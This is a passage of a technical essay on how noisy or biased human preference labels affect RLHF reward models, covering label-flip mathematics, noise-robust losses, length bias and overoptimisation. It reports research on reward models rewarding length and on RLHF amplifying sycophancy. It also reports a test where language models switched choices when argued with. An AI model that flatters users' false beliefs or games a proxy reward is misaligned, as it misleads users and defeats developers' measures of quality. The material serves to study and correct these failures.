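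The repeats should be a random sample of ordinary pairs, including ties. Every rater should do them, since people who volunteer to come back may be unusually careful. Some repeats should be the same for all raters, because otherwise a rater who happens to get many close calls will look careless. Recording the strength of each first choice lets the developer check whether contradictions are concentrated among slight preferences, as they were in the memory study.

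Most repeats should come several days after the first showing, under the same instructions and with the two responses swapped in half of the pairs. A smaller set should compare the start of a shift with the end, and ordinary days with days when the rater has read a lot of distressing material. For this set, the developer should record whether the rater's choice changed and, if so, which response they switched to. If tired raters switch to shorter responses as often as to longer ones, the changes are probably noise with respect to length, but if they mostly switch to shorter ones, fatigue is adding a systematic error.

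Retest results should also stay separate from agreement with other raters. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) describes software that combines the two into one reliability score, with an adjustable weight on each. A consistent rater with unusual tastes could get the same score as an inconsistent rater with common tastes, although only the inconsistent rater needs to be more careful.

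## What random label errors do to a reward model

Raters who make random mistakes can train a model that is more accurate than they are. The psychologists Lewis Goldberg and Robyn Dawes described this effect in papers published in 1970 and 1971. They fitted regressions to people's judgments and found that the regressions often predicted the criterion better than the people had. Such a regression models the judge by giving each cue the judge's usual weight and applying those weights identically to every case.

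### When a model beats its judge

The accuracy of a model of the judge follows from the lens model equation. The model's prediction is Ŷ_s, the weighted sum of cues, and its covariance with the criterion is G R_e R_s. Dividing this covariance by R_s, the standard deviation of Ŷ_s, gives a correlation of G R_e.

The judge's own achievement is G R_e R_s plus the term containing C. The model is therefore more accurate whenever

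G R_e (1 − R_s) > C √(1 − R_e²) √(1 − R_s²)

The left side is the accuracy the judge loses through inconsistency, and the right side is the accuracy the judge gains from information the model lacks. If G, R_e and R_s are all 0.8, the judge needs a C above 0.36 to beat the model.

Ana, Ben and Carla all have an achievement of 0.48. A model of Ana would reach 0.80 and pick the better response in 80 per cent of pairs, while Ana herself picks it in 66 per cent. Models of Ben and Carla would stay at 0.48 because neither rater has lapses to remove.

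Across the 259 task environments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, G R_e averaged 0.64 and achievement 0.55, which correspond to choosing correctly in about 72 and 69 per cent of pairs. They warn that a real test needs cases not used to fit the model. The model's advantage was smaller when judges had to find the cues themselves and when the cues overlapped, both of which are true of preference rating. It was larger when judges had no chance to learn during the task, which is true of many preference raters.

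Kaufmann and Wittmann left out studies with feedback and still found that models of judges had an average advantage of 0.07 over the judges themselves across 52 tasks. The advantage was 0.12 for novices and 0.03 for experts. The model was at least as accurate as the judge in about four fifths of the tasks. In a study by Dawes, a committee selected graduate students using four cues, and a model of the committee predicted later faculty ratings better than the committee did, by 0.06. In four weather forecasting tasks, the model had no advantage. The average advantage was 0.23 after correcting for measurement error, but that figure comes from a smaller set of studies, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.07.

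### How far a reward model is a model of its raters

A reward model learns from raters' choices and gives the same response the same score every time, so it also removes lapses. It can learn stable habits and knowledge missing from a researcher's list of cues, including some of what makes C positive.

If a reward model learned everything stable about a rater's judgments, its correlation with the criterion would be the rater's achievement divided by the square root of the retest reliability. For Ana this is 0.48 / 0.6, or 0.80 again. The study of preferences about AI memory implied a reliability of about 0.54. A model trained on a rater with that reliability and an achievement of 0.44 could reach a correlation of 0.60. It would then choose correctly about 70 per cent of the time, compared with about 65 per cent for the rater.

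Real reward models fall short of this limit because they are trained on a finite number of labels, and because a large network that sees the same pairs repeatedly can memorise individual labelling mistakes. Developers also pool labels from many people, which produces a model of the average rater. Pooling partly cancels the raters' personal quirks but keeps the habits they share.

### What flipped labels do to the scores

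The random error in the Bradley-Terry formula is concentrated on close pairs. Other mistakes, such as clicking the wrong button or answering without reading, are as likely on clear pairs as on close ones. Suppose that a fraction p of careful choices would favour response A, and that each label is then flipped with probability e, whatever the responses are. The share of labels that favour A is

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

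With p = 0.9 and e = 0.2, q is 0.74. Subtracting one half from both sides gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½), so A keeps its majority as long as e is below one half, but its lead in the scores shrinks. The table shows the lead a reward model would learn from clean labels and from labels with e = 0.2.

| Careful choices for A | Lead with clean labels | Labels for A after flips | Lead after flips | Share of lead left |
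|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 | 59% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 | 56% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79.4% | 1.35 | 29% |

Random label flips shrink large reward leads by a greater proportion than small ones. A response with dangerous advice, which 99 per cent of careful choices would reject, ends up only slightly further behind than a clumsy response that 90 per cent would reject. If every lead shrank by half instead, a developer could compensate by halving the RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model.

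The shrunken leads also no longer add up. If A leads B by 2.20 and B leads C by 2.20, A should lead C by 4.39. After flips, the first two leads are 1.05 each, but the labels comparing A with C imply a lead of only 1.34, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons exactly. The ranking still stays the same if every pair of responses is compared equally often. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard training then ranks responses by their average share of wins, and flips change all these averages by the same order-preserving formula.

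Random flips mainly increase the number of labels the developer needs. If each label is flipped with probability e, then near a tie the labels' departure from an even split is multiplied by 1 − 2e, while their random scatter stays about the same, so the number of labels needed to detect the departure grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)².

| Flip rate | Share of a small lead left | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
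| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times as many |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times as many |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times as many |
| 40% | 20% | 25 times as many |

If raters who choose carefully prefer response A to response B 60% of the time, about 100 labels without random errors are enough to put A's lead two standard errors above zero. If a fifth of the labels are randomly flipped, it takes about 280. These labels can come from different pairs, because a reward model learns from what similar pairs have in common.

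### Training on deliberately corrupted labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the HH-RLHF dataset. He trained reward models from two language models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion), and tested them on pairs with their original labels. Swapping about 16 per cent of the training labels for DeBERTa, and 33 per cent for Gemma, halved the average margin by which the models preferred the chosen response.

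In theory, small margins should halve when 25 per cent of labels are flipped at random, and large margins should halve at a lower flip rate. The mistakes already in HH-RLHF don't change this, because each round of random flips multiplies a small margin by a factor that depends only on that round's flip rate. Gemma's margins therefore shrank less than a perfectly fitted model's would have. One possible reason is that Wu trained for a single pass through the data, which may not have been enough for the margins to reach their final values.

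Accuracy changed much less than the margins. The figures here are for DeBERTa.

| Labels swapped | Drop in accuracy | Test pairs on which the prediction changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

Wu considers the small drops in accuracy dangerous because a developer who monitors only accuracy would not notice the damage. But the flip formula also predicts small drops, since shrinking the margin between two responses does not change their order. The measured drops somewhat understate the harm because the test labels contain mistakes too. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong, a measured drop of 0.9 points corresponds to a true drop of 1.8. Some of the predictions that changed would probably have changed with any retraining.

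As the labels got noisier, the correlation between response length and score rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent swapped. Swapping half of the labels removed all their information about quality. The model still ranked responses partly by length (a rank correlation of 0.39), although its scores were then very close together. So random errors can make a reward model more prone to biases that don't come from the raters.

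Wu also swapped the labels on either the 30 per cent of pairs with the largest margins (the clear pairs) or the 30 per cent with the smallest (the close pairs). Swapping the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal in both models, while swapping the clear pairs left it largely intact. DeBERTa's predictions changed on 40 per cent of test pairs after the close pairs were swapped, and on 23 per cent after the clear pairs were swapped.

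This result would be a problem for reward models, because people contradict themselves most on close pairs. But it is hard to reconcile with the theory, in which reversing the clearest preferences should do at least as much harm. Wu also reversed every label in the chosen group, which ordinary carelessness wouldn't do. A rater who can barely tell two responses apart picks the worse one up to half the time, which removes information but doesn't reverse the preference. The result needs replication before a developer pays to relabel close pairs.

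Finally, Wu used the corrupted reward models to select responses. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, each reward model selected the one it scored highest, and the model trained on the original labels scored that selection. Selecting with uncorrupted labels raised this score by 0.335, and the gain fell to about zero when half of the labels were swapped. The 0.335 gain is inflated because the models that selected and scored the responses were trained on the same labels.

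The highest score each corrupted model gave kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimization. It happens with any scoring rule, even a random one, because the highest of 64 scores is on average higher than the highest of four. A developer therefore can't tell from a reward model's own scores whether selection is working.

### Random directions and random strengths

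*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) reports a similar test with graded labels from HelpSteer2, whose raters also recorded how strong each preference was on a seven-step scale with a tie in the middle. The reward model learns thresholds that divide the difference between two responses' scores into these seven steps. The researchers replaced some labels with a random step and measured how often the model ranked pairs correctly on RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs have an agreed better response.

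A randomly replaced label points the right way half the time, so replacing a share c of the labels has the same effect on direction as flipping c/2 of them.

| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% |

The model still learned a lot with three quarters of the labels replaced, and its performance collapsed only when all of them were. Afsharrad and colleagues write that performance with 25 per cent replaced matches the clean baseline. That holds on their second benchmark, RM-Bench, but on RewardBench the average fell by 3.9 points.

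In another test they moved labels one step up or down at random. Even when they moved every label, the RewardBench average was 84.6 per cent. They call this a systematic shift, but its direction is random. A single step can strengthen or weaken a preference, or change a slight preference into a tie or a tie into a slight preference, but it can't turn a preference for A into a preference for B. The test therefore shows that a reward model can tolerate careless reports of strength, but not that it can tolerate raters who consistently lean towards one kind of response.

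### Would raters notice a wrong label?

Wu used a method from psychology called choice blindness to test whether raters catch their own mistakes when asked to explain or confirm a choice. Fifty online crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After four of the choices, Wu showed them the response they had rejected, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify it.

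The crowdworkers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went unnoticed. Thirty-nine of the 50 crowdworkers missed all four of their swaps. In an earlier study of choices between photographs of faces, people missed 87 per cent of the swaps.

Wu's study is good evidence against using a written explanation to check a label, since many of the crowdworkers defended a choice they had not made. But the 91 per cent is not a rate of label error, because Wu swapped the responses after the crowdworkers had chosen, when they could no longer see the two side by side. The figure also doesn't prove that they had no real preference. In 69 cases the explanation matched the response they had originally picked, which suggests that they remembered their reasons without noticing the swap. In 42 cases it matched the swapped response, and in 71 it was too vague to match either.

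Wu ran a comparable test on 15 language models from eight companies. He told each model, wrongly, that it had preferred the other response. Nine models accepted this claim in at most 1.5 per cent of cases, and the other six in 4 to 33 per cent. But many relied on rereading their earlier reasoning. When DeepSeek-R1 had given its choice without reasons, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. When Wu instead argued for the other response, the typical model switched to it 91 per cent of the time. Most of these models are now old, but the results are a reason to collect an AI judge's label in a fresh conversation and not to let anyone argue with the judge.

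### How noisy are the common datasets?

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a range of 20 to 40 per cent for the share of wrong labels in real preference data. Any such figure depends on what counts as the right label, and researchers have used at least three standards.

One way to check a label is to compare it with another person's choice. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the raters behind HH-RLHF about 63 per cent of the time, and Wu's crowdworkers agreed with the existing labels 56.1 per cent of the time. Wu infers from the 63 per cent figure that 10 to 15 per cent of the labels are noise. But if researchers and raters erred independently and equally often, each would have to be wrong about 25 per cent of the time to produce that level of agreement. The disagreement could also come entirely from different preferences,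 without errors by either group.

A second standard is the rater's own usual choice. If all pairs were equally hard, about 20 per cent of the labels in the memory study were lapses by this standard. This figure is the closest to e in the flip formula, but it comes from ten people.

The third standard is a statistical model's prediction. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions, where the classifier is trained on the same data.

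| Dataset | Who labelled it | Labels flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 39.0% |
| SHP (Reddit votes) | People | 47.8% |

These percentages reflect how predictable the labels are more than how often they are wrong. If raters always picked the longer response, a classifier would learn the rule and flag almost nothing. A very high figure may mean only that the classifier could not predict the labels.

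The way Pan and colleagues prepared the data probably inflates their figure of 39 per cent for HH-RLHF. They list 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 training pairs, so they apparently labelled each response separately as good or bad. But the better of two responses can still be poor, and a classifier that sees it alone may well disagree with its label even if the rater chose correctly. The 39 per cent therefore doesn't estimate how many choices were wrong.

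Labels can also be wrong through no fault of the rater. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback that went unnoticed for months after release. Fixing it changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. Adjusting for careless raters would not have been a sensible response to this bug.

### Repeated labels and the reliability of each rater

The simplest remedy for random errors is to have several people label the same item and take a majority vote. If each person is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time with three people and 5.8 per cent with five.

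Majority votes are an expensive way to train a reward model, though. Suppose the developer wants the model to learn a weak general pattern, such as a slight preference for cited sources, and 20 per cent of individual labels are wrong. Three single labels on different pairs then contain about 1.7 times as much information about the pattern as one majority vote of three. Repeated labels make more sense for test sets, where each label has to be right, and for pairs that are costly to produce. They also let the developer estimate how reliable each rater is.

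This works even without known answers. If two raters err independently with probabilities e_1 and e_2, and a is their rate of agreement, then

2a − 1 = (1 − 2e_1)(1 − 2e_2)

Suppose the first rater agrees with the second on 74 per cent of pairs and with the third on 66 per cent, and the second and third agree on 62 per cent. Doubling each agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (1 − 2e_1)² = 0.64, so the first rater's error rate, e_1, is 10 per cent. The same calculation gives 20 per cent for the second rater and 30 per cent for the third.

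A developer who knows each rater's error rate e can weight that rater's vote by log((1 − e) / e). Raters with error rates of 10%, 20% and 30% get weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.85. If the second and third raters disagree with the first, their combined weight is 2.24, so the vote is almost a tie instead of two to one. If each comparison has only one label, the developer can put that rater's error rate into the flip formula when training the reward model.

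These estimates hold only if each pair has one right answer and raters' errors are independent. A careful rater with unusual tastes will look unreliable, and two raters who share a bias will look more reliable than they are. Shared errors also limit how much voting can improve the labels, which is why it helped so little in the study by Jain and colleagues.

### Changing the loss

Developers with one label per pair can instead change the loss, the penalty that training minimises. L(w, l) is the usual loss, where w is the response labelled as the winner and l is the loser. L(l, w) is the loss if the label were reversed.

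Label smoothing trains on the loss (1 − e)L(w, l) + eL(l, w), which discourages extreme scores by treating every label as slightly doubtful. But it doesn't undo the shrinkage. If 74 per cent of labels favour A and e is 0.2, the smoothed model learns a probability of 0.64, even further from the original 0.9.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan proposed a loss in 2024 that does undo it on average:

((1 − e)L(w, l) − eL(l, w)) / (1 − 2e)

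To see why, suppose A is the right choice. With probability 1 − e the label is correct, and the numerator is (1 − e)L(A, B) − eL(B, A). With probability e it is reversed, and the numerator is (1 − e)L(B, A) − eL(A, B). Averaged over both cases, the L(B, A) terms cancel and the numerator is [(1 − e)² − e²]L(A, B), which equals (1 − 2e)L(A, B). Dividing by 1 − 2e gives L(A, B), the penalty that a correct label would have given.

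The correction restores the size of the margins but not the lost information, so the developer still needs 2.8 times as many labels at e = 0.2. The correction can also be unstable. If the model puts the labelled winner ten points ahead, the corrected penalty is about −3.3, and it keeps falling as the lead grows. Training therefore pushes a model that can memorise individual pairs towards ever larger margins.

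The developer also has to know e, the share of labels flipped at random. If 74 per cent of labels are for A, the correct value of 0.2 recovers the original 90 per cent. A guess of 0.25 gives 98 per cent, which puts A's reward 3.9 points ahead instead of 2.2. Any guess above 0.26 implies a probability above 1.

Wang and colleagues propose a loss that is more stable. With a = e / (1 − e) and Δ for the labelled winner's lead, it is

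−log((exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1))

Apart from a constant, this penalty is the negative logarithm of e + (1 − 2e) sigmoid(Δ), the earlier flip formula with sigmoid(Δ) in place of p. The standard penalty grows without limit as a label contradicts the model's prediction more strongly, but this one levels off at about 1.4 for e = 0.2, so a label that looks badly wrong has almost no effect on training.

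The researchers compared the losses by having each reward model pick the best of 20 responses. GPT-5 then judged the pick against the language model's default response. The table averages the win rates over two small language models and two datasets, HH-RLHF and a set of Reddit summaries.

| Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.0% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
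| Label smoothing | 76.5% | 71.3% | 63.2% |
| Corrected loss of 2024 | 74.9% | 73.0% | 64.5% |
| Wang and colleagues' loss | 78.3% | 76.0% | 70.0% |

Smoothing made little difference, and the 2024 correction helped only once the researchers had added flips. Their own loss did best in every column. It also did best with larger models trained on UltraFeedback, where the 2024 correction raised one model's win rate from 54.3 to 63.9 per cent but lowered the other's from 68.9 to 63.6 per cent. The test was favourable to the losses because the added flips were independent of the responses, as the losses assume.

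Wang and colleagues also prove that their loss still finds the best solution if the developer guesses too high an error rate. The proof assumes that every true preference is certain, so that p is always 0 or 1. If real preferences vary in strength, too high a guess erases the differences. With a guess of 0.3, the loss would push the favoured response towards an unlimited lead whether 74 or 79 per cent of labels favoured it.

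### When the error rate depends on the responses

All of these corrections use one error rate, or one per rater, but mistakes are more common on some pairs than on others. If raters make random errors more often on chemistry than on small talk, the ranking of answers stays the same in both. But the margins between answers' scores shrink more in chemistry, so training pushes the chatbot less towards good answers in the subject where raters most need help.

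Pan and colleagues designed a method for errors that vary in this way, which compares each label with the model's predictions for similar responses and ignores the labels that fit worst. They tested it on single responses labelled good or bad, after flipping some of the labels. With the method, the model explained 31 per cent of the variance in the true labels on HelpSteer, up from 9 per cent, and 77 per cent on PKU-SafeRLHF, up from 64 per cent. They acknowledge that the method relies on correct labels being more consistent with one another than wrong ones. If most raters are impressed by a confident tone, the method will discard the labels of the few who checked the facts, because those labels will fit worst.

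Correcting for the average error rate can make a bias worse. Suppose the longer response is better in half of all pairs. Raters pick the wrong response in 10 per cent of the pairs where the longer one is better, and in 30 per cent of those where the shorter one is. Their overall error rate is 20 per cent, as in the earlier examples, but they choose the longer response in 60 per cent of comparisons. A reward model that can't distinguish better responses from worse ones will give the longer one a bonus of 0.41 points. Correcting for 20 per cent random flips raises the 60 per cent to 67 and the bonus to 0.69. The developer could discover the mistake only by checking some pairs independently, because raters who made no errors and liked longer responses could have produced the same labels.

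## What mismatched cue weights do to a reward model

More labels do not help when raters weigh the cues badly. As the data grow, the reward model's weights converge on the raters' weights, and a chatbot trained on the reward model's scores learns the same weights.

### A preference for length

Suppose that the quality of a response depends on its accuracy and completeness, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6, and not at all on its length. Raters give the three cues weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8. Each cue is a difference between two responses, with a standard deviation of 1, and the cues are uncorrelated. The squares of the criterion's weights add up to 1, so the cues predict quality perfectly (R_e = 1). The squares of the raters' weights add up to 0.96, so the raters are very consistent (R_s = 0.98). Matching is then

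G = (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0 × 0.8) / (1 × 0.98) = 0.57

The raters' achievement is 0.56, so they pick the better response in 69 per cent of pairs. A reward model trained on unlimited labels would remove the remaining noise and reach 0.57, which is still 69 per cent. For Ana, whose only problem was noise, removing it raised the share of correct picks from 66 to 80 per cent.

The usual checks would not reveal the problem, because two of these raters would agree on 91 per cent of pairs and the reward model would predict 94 per cent of their new choices. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also warn that quality control based on agreement does not remove a bias that raters share.

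Nearly all of the errors favour the longer response, though. These raters choose the longer response in 80 per cent of pairs, and 38 per cent of those choices are wrong. When they choose the shorter response, they are wrong only 4 per cent of the time, because it has to be much more accurate or complete for them to choose it.

### Training against the learned score

The penalty in RLHF limits the KL divergence, a measure of how far the language model's responses have moved from those of the starting model. If the cues follow normal distributions among the starting model's responses, the score rises most for a given divergence when the average of each cue shifts in proportion to its weight times its variance. The resulting gain in quality is G times what the right weights would have produced at the same divergence. Training on the raters' score would therefore deliver 57 per cent of the possible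 improvement.

That figure assumes that the language model's responses vary as much in accuracy as in length. In practice, adding words is easier than knowing more facts. Suppose that accuracy and completeness each have a standard deviation of 0.5 among responses to the same prompt, while length still has a standard deviation of 1. G for these responses is then 0.33, and length accounts for 89 per cent of the rise in the score. A value of G measured on the raters' pairs can therefore overstate G for the responses produced in training.

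Quality would still rise slowly, because accuracy and completeness also improve a little. It would fall only if extra length eventually does harm. Suppose a response loses 0.05d² points of quality, where d is the number of standard deviations between its length and the starting average. This loss would be barely detectable in the raters' pairs. With optimisation of strength s, the learned score rises by 0.72s and quality changes by 0.14s − 0.032s².

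| Strength (s) | Average length | Learned score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.8 | +0.72 | +0.11 |
| 2 | +1.6 | +1.44 | +0.15 |
| 4 | +3.2 | +2.88 | +0.05 |
| 6 | +4.8 | +4.32 | −0.31 |

Quality peaks at a strength of about 2.2 and then falls, but the learned score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only the score would miss the decline.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. In place of human raters, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, to label 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. When they picked the best of n responses according to a small model, the gold score followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are constants. The quality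 column above has the same shape. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses that move outside the range of the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps. In the same setting, they had seen language models produce very long answers where a short one would have been better.

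In this experiment the gold model always chose the response with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no error. The gold score fell only because the small models copied the gold model imperfectly, and more labels reduced the fall. Gao and colleagues note that in a real project over-optimisation also comes from labels that do not match what people actually want, which their setup leaves out. The length example isolates this second source.

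More data can even make the problem worse by encouraging a developer to optimise further. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives how far a developer can safely optimise with M comparisons. The achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M or of the divergence, whichever is smaller, so the divergence should grow with log M. The rule fitted the paper's experiments closely, with an R² of 97 to 99 per cent, but a gold model supplied the labels there too. If every labelled response is relevant to every prompt, 100,000 comparisons would allow a divergence of about 11.5. But in the length example, quality peaks at a divergence of 1.7 and drops below its starting level at 6.9, no matter how many labels the developer has.

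### Length in early RLHF

Longer responses were the most visible result of RLHF in the early 2020s. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three datasets. On WebGPT, a dataset of human preferences between long answers to questions, training lengthened the average response from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). To find out how much of the gain in reward came from length, they compared responses of similar length from before and after training.

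| Dataset | Source of preferences | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 2% |
| RLCD | Generated automatically | 27% |
| Stack | Votes on a technical forum | 53% |

They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting language model beat the starting model in 56 per cent of comparisons, against 58 per cent for ordinary RLHF. On RLCD the figures were 64 and 63 per cent.

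The judges in these comparisons were AI models, which may favour length themselves, but they did not simply pick the longer response. The longest of eight responses from the starting WebGPT model averaged 141 tokens and won 48 per cent of the time. Training on length gave shorter responses, averaging 118 tokens, that won more often. So part of the benefit of that training came from other changes that accompanied the extra length. The experiment shows that the learned reward improved little on a word count, but not that length was worthless to readers.

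### How a slight preference for agreement grows

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies prompts in which the user expresses a false belief. A response either agrees with the belief or corrects it. The paper proves that light optimisation makes agreement more common if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones, and less common if their average reward is lower.

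Suppose that raters choose the agreeing response in 55 per cent of comparisons with a correcting one. The Bradley-Terry formula then scores agreeing responses log(55/45), or 0.20 points, higher. If nothing else affects the scores, optimisation multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.2s), where the strength s is one divided by the coefficient of the KL penalty. A language model that agreed with 30 per cent of false beliefs before training would agree with 34 per cent at a strength of 1 and 76 per cent at a strength of 10. Singhal and colleagues used a coefficient of 0.04, or a strength of 25, at which agreement would reach 98 per cent if training reached its theoretical optimum.

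A majority preference for agreement does not always have this effect, because a few strong preferences against agreement can outweigh many slight preferences for it in the average. If agreeing responses win 60 per cent of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1 per cent of the time in the tenth, they win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average lead is −0.09 points.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong answer or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with the reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. When the highest-scoring of N responses was picked, increasing N made agreement more common on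 those prompts and less common on the others.

This confirms the second half of the mechanism, that a reward model's scores affect the behaviour of the model trained on them. The first half, that raters' preferences affect those scores, rests on theory and on the earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that raters reward agreement. Some of these reward models may instead have scored agreement highly only because they could not identify the right answer.

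Shapira and colleagues suggest that the bias may be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer a response that confirms it. Nobody appears to have tested this on preference data. A developer could do so by having independent raters label the responses to some prompts.

### Inherited weights and added shortcuts

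A reward model can rely on a cue more heavily than its raters do. In the length example, a perfect model of the raters would give scores that correlate 0.82 with length. If the actual correlation were 0.95, the difference would come from the reward model. Fixing this kind of shortcut requires more varied data or a better reward model, whereas weights learned from the raters need different labels or a correction.

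The WebGPT reward model probably did both. Its scores correlated 0.72 with length, although Singhal and colleagues found only a slight tendency for the longer response to win in the training data. These findings are not directly comparable, because noise in the labels makes the raters' preference for length look weaker than it is. The model predicted 61.5 per cent of choices, which implies an R of about 0.35 under the normal assumption. If raters had chosen the longer response in 55 per cent of pairs, length would correlate 0.16 with their judgments and 0.44 with the scores of a faithful model, still well below the observed 0.72.

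A model is more likely to rely on shortcuts when it has little capacity or the labels contain little information. In Wu's experiments with swapped labels, scores depended more on length as random errors increased. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which covers DPO and similar methods, finds that smaller language models extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length.

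Reward models in 2026 still have such biases. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five features of style, including length in characters and the number of paragraphs. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models favour the style of particular language models by measuring how much more predictable a response is to one language model than to a panel of others. This difference in predictability accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in reward ranks on average, but for 4 to 16 per cent with individual language models. Raters usually don't know which model wrote a response, so they are unlikely to have meant to favour a particular model, though they may have liked features of its style.

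To find out whether a preference for a feature such as headings came from the raters or the reward model, a developer can change only that feature of a response. Raters choose between the two versions, and the reward model scores both. If the scores differ but raters are indifferent, the reward model added the preference. The preference came from the raters if they favour the version with headings as strongly as the scores do.

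### Taking one cue out

The most direct correction is to give length its own term during training and leave that term out when scoring responses. In the example, this leaves weights of 0.4 on both accuracy and completeness, and G rises from 0.57 to 0.99. The reward model would then pick the better response in 95 per cent of pairs. But it would predict only 69 per cent of the raters' choices, down from 94, so a developer who tested the correction on held-out labels from the same raters would reject it.

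With real data the correction is harder, because longer responses are often more complete. A reward model that cannot recognise completeness directly may use length as a proxy, so removing the effect of length also removes some information about quality. Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT data so that the longer response won half the time at every length difference. The reward model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but its accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely above chance, so it had evidently learned little besides length. On RLCD, balancing only lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.62. Another change to reward-model training worked better on WebGPT, lowering the correlation to 0.35 without reducing accuracy.

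Correcting one cue also leaves the others uncorrected. Suppose the raters in the example also give a weight of 0.3 to headings, which do nothing for quality, and that headings vary as much as length. After the developer removes length, the same divergence raises the number of headings 2.2 times as much as before. The gains in accuracy and completeness grow by the same factor, so the correction is still worthwhile, but the developer has to look for the next bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this redirection of optimisation pressure as a general effect of correcting a single bias. The 2024 study of DPO-like methods likewise found that a length correction did not relieve over-optimisation and might have made it worse.

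Alternatively, more careful judges can relabel the affected pairs. In the example, checking every pair in which the longer response won would catch 97 per cent of the errors, but those pairs make up four fifths of the data. Starting with the pairs that differ most in length makes sense, because the raters' choices there contain the least information about accuracy. Training only on pairs in which the shorter response won would not work, even though those choices are reliable, because the reward model would learn that short responses are better.

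### A small trusted set

A few hundred or a few thousand careful labels can correct a much larger biased set without anyone naming the bias. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, start from an existing method that works with three updates to the model. T is the update that the trusted labels imply, S is the update from the cheap labels on the same small set of pairs, and L is the update from the cheap labels on the large set. The method trains on

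T + λ(L − S)

L and S come from the same source and share the same bias, so the bias cancels in the bracket. The constant λ changes only how noisy the update is. But T comes from few labels, and its noise limits how precise the update can be, no matter how much cheap data we add.

ABC-Align accepts some bias in exchange for less noise. It trains on aT + bL + (1 − a − b)S, which keeps a fraction 1 − a of the cheap labels' bias. With a very large cheap set, the best value is

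a = bias² / (bias² + V/n)

where n is the number of trusted labels and V is the variance in their updates that the cheap labels cannot predict. If the squared bias equals V/n, a is 0.5. With ten times as many trusted labels, it rises to 0.91. The method adjusts a and b during training, without the developer having to know the bias.

Frankel and colleagues first tested this on artificial data that separate the two kinds of error. The true reward was a weighted sum of 20 features. The 50 trusted labels were based on the right weights, with random noise added at a level of 0.5. The 5,000 cheap labels had no noise, but their weights were shifted in a fixed direction by an amount μ, from 0 to 1. Up to a shift of 0.4, ABC-Align was nearly as accurate as training on the cheap labels alone, and more accurate than the earlier correction methods or training on the trusted labels alone. With larger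 shifts it relied more on the trusted labels, and its accuracy declined gradually. If the true weights have a length of 1 and the shift is at right angles to them, the largest shift lowers G to 0.71. The raters in the length example would be a harder case, because their G is 0.57.

They also trained a reward model on real preference data. Five per cent of the labels were trusted, and the rest came from weaker reward models, which disagreed with people mainly over style, such as length and formatting. The table shows the accuracy of the trained reward model.

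| Agreement of cheap labels with people | Trusted labels only | Both sets, uncorrected | ABC-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
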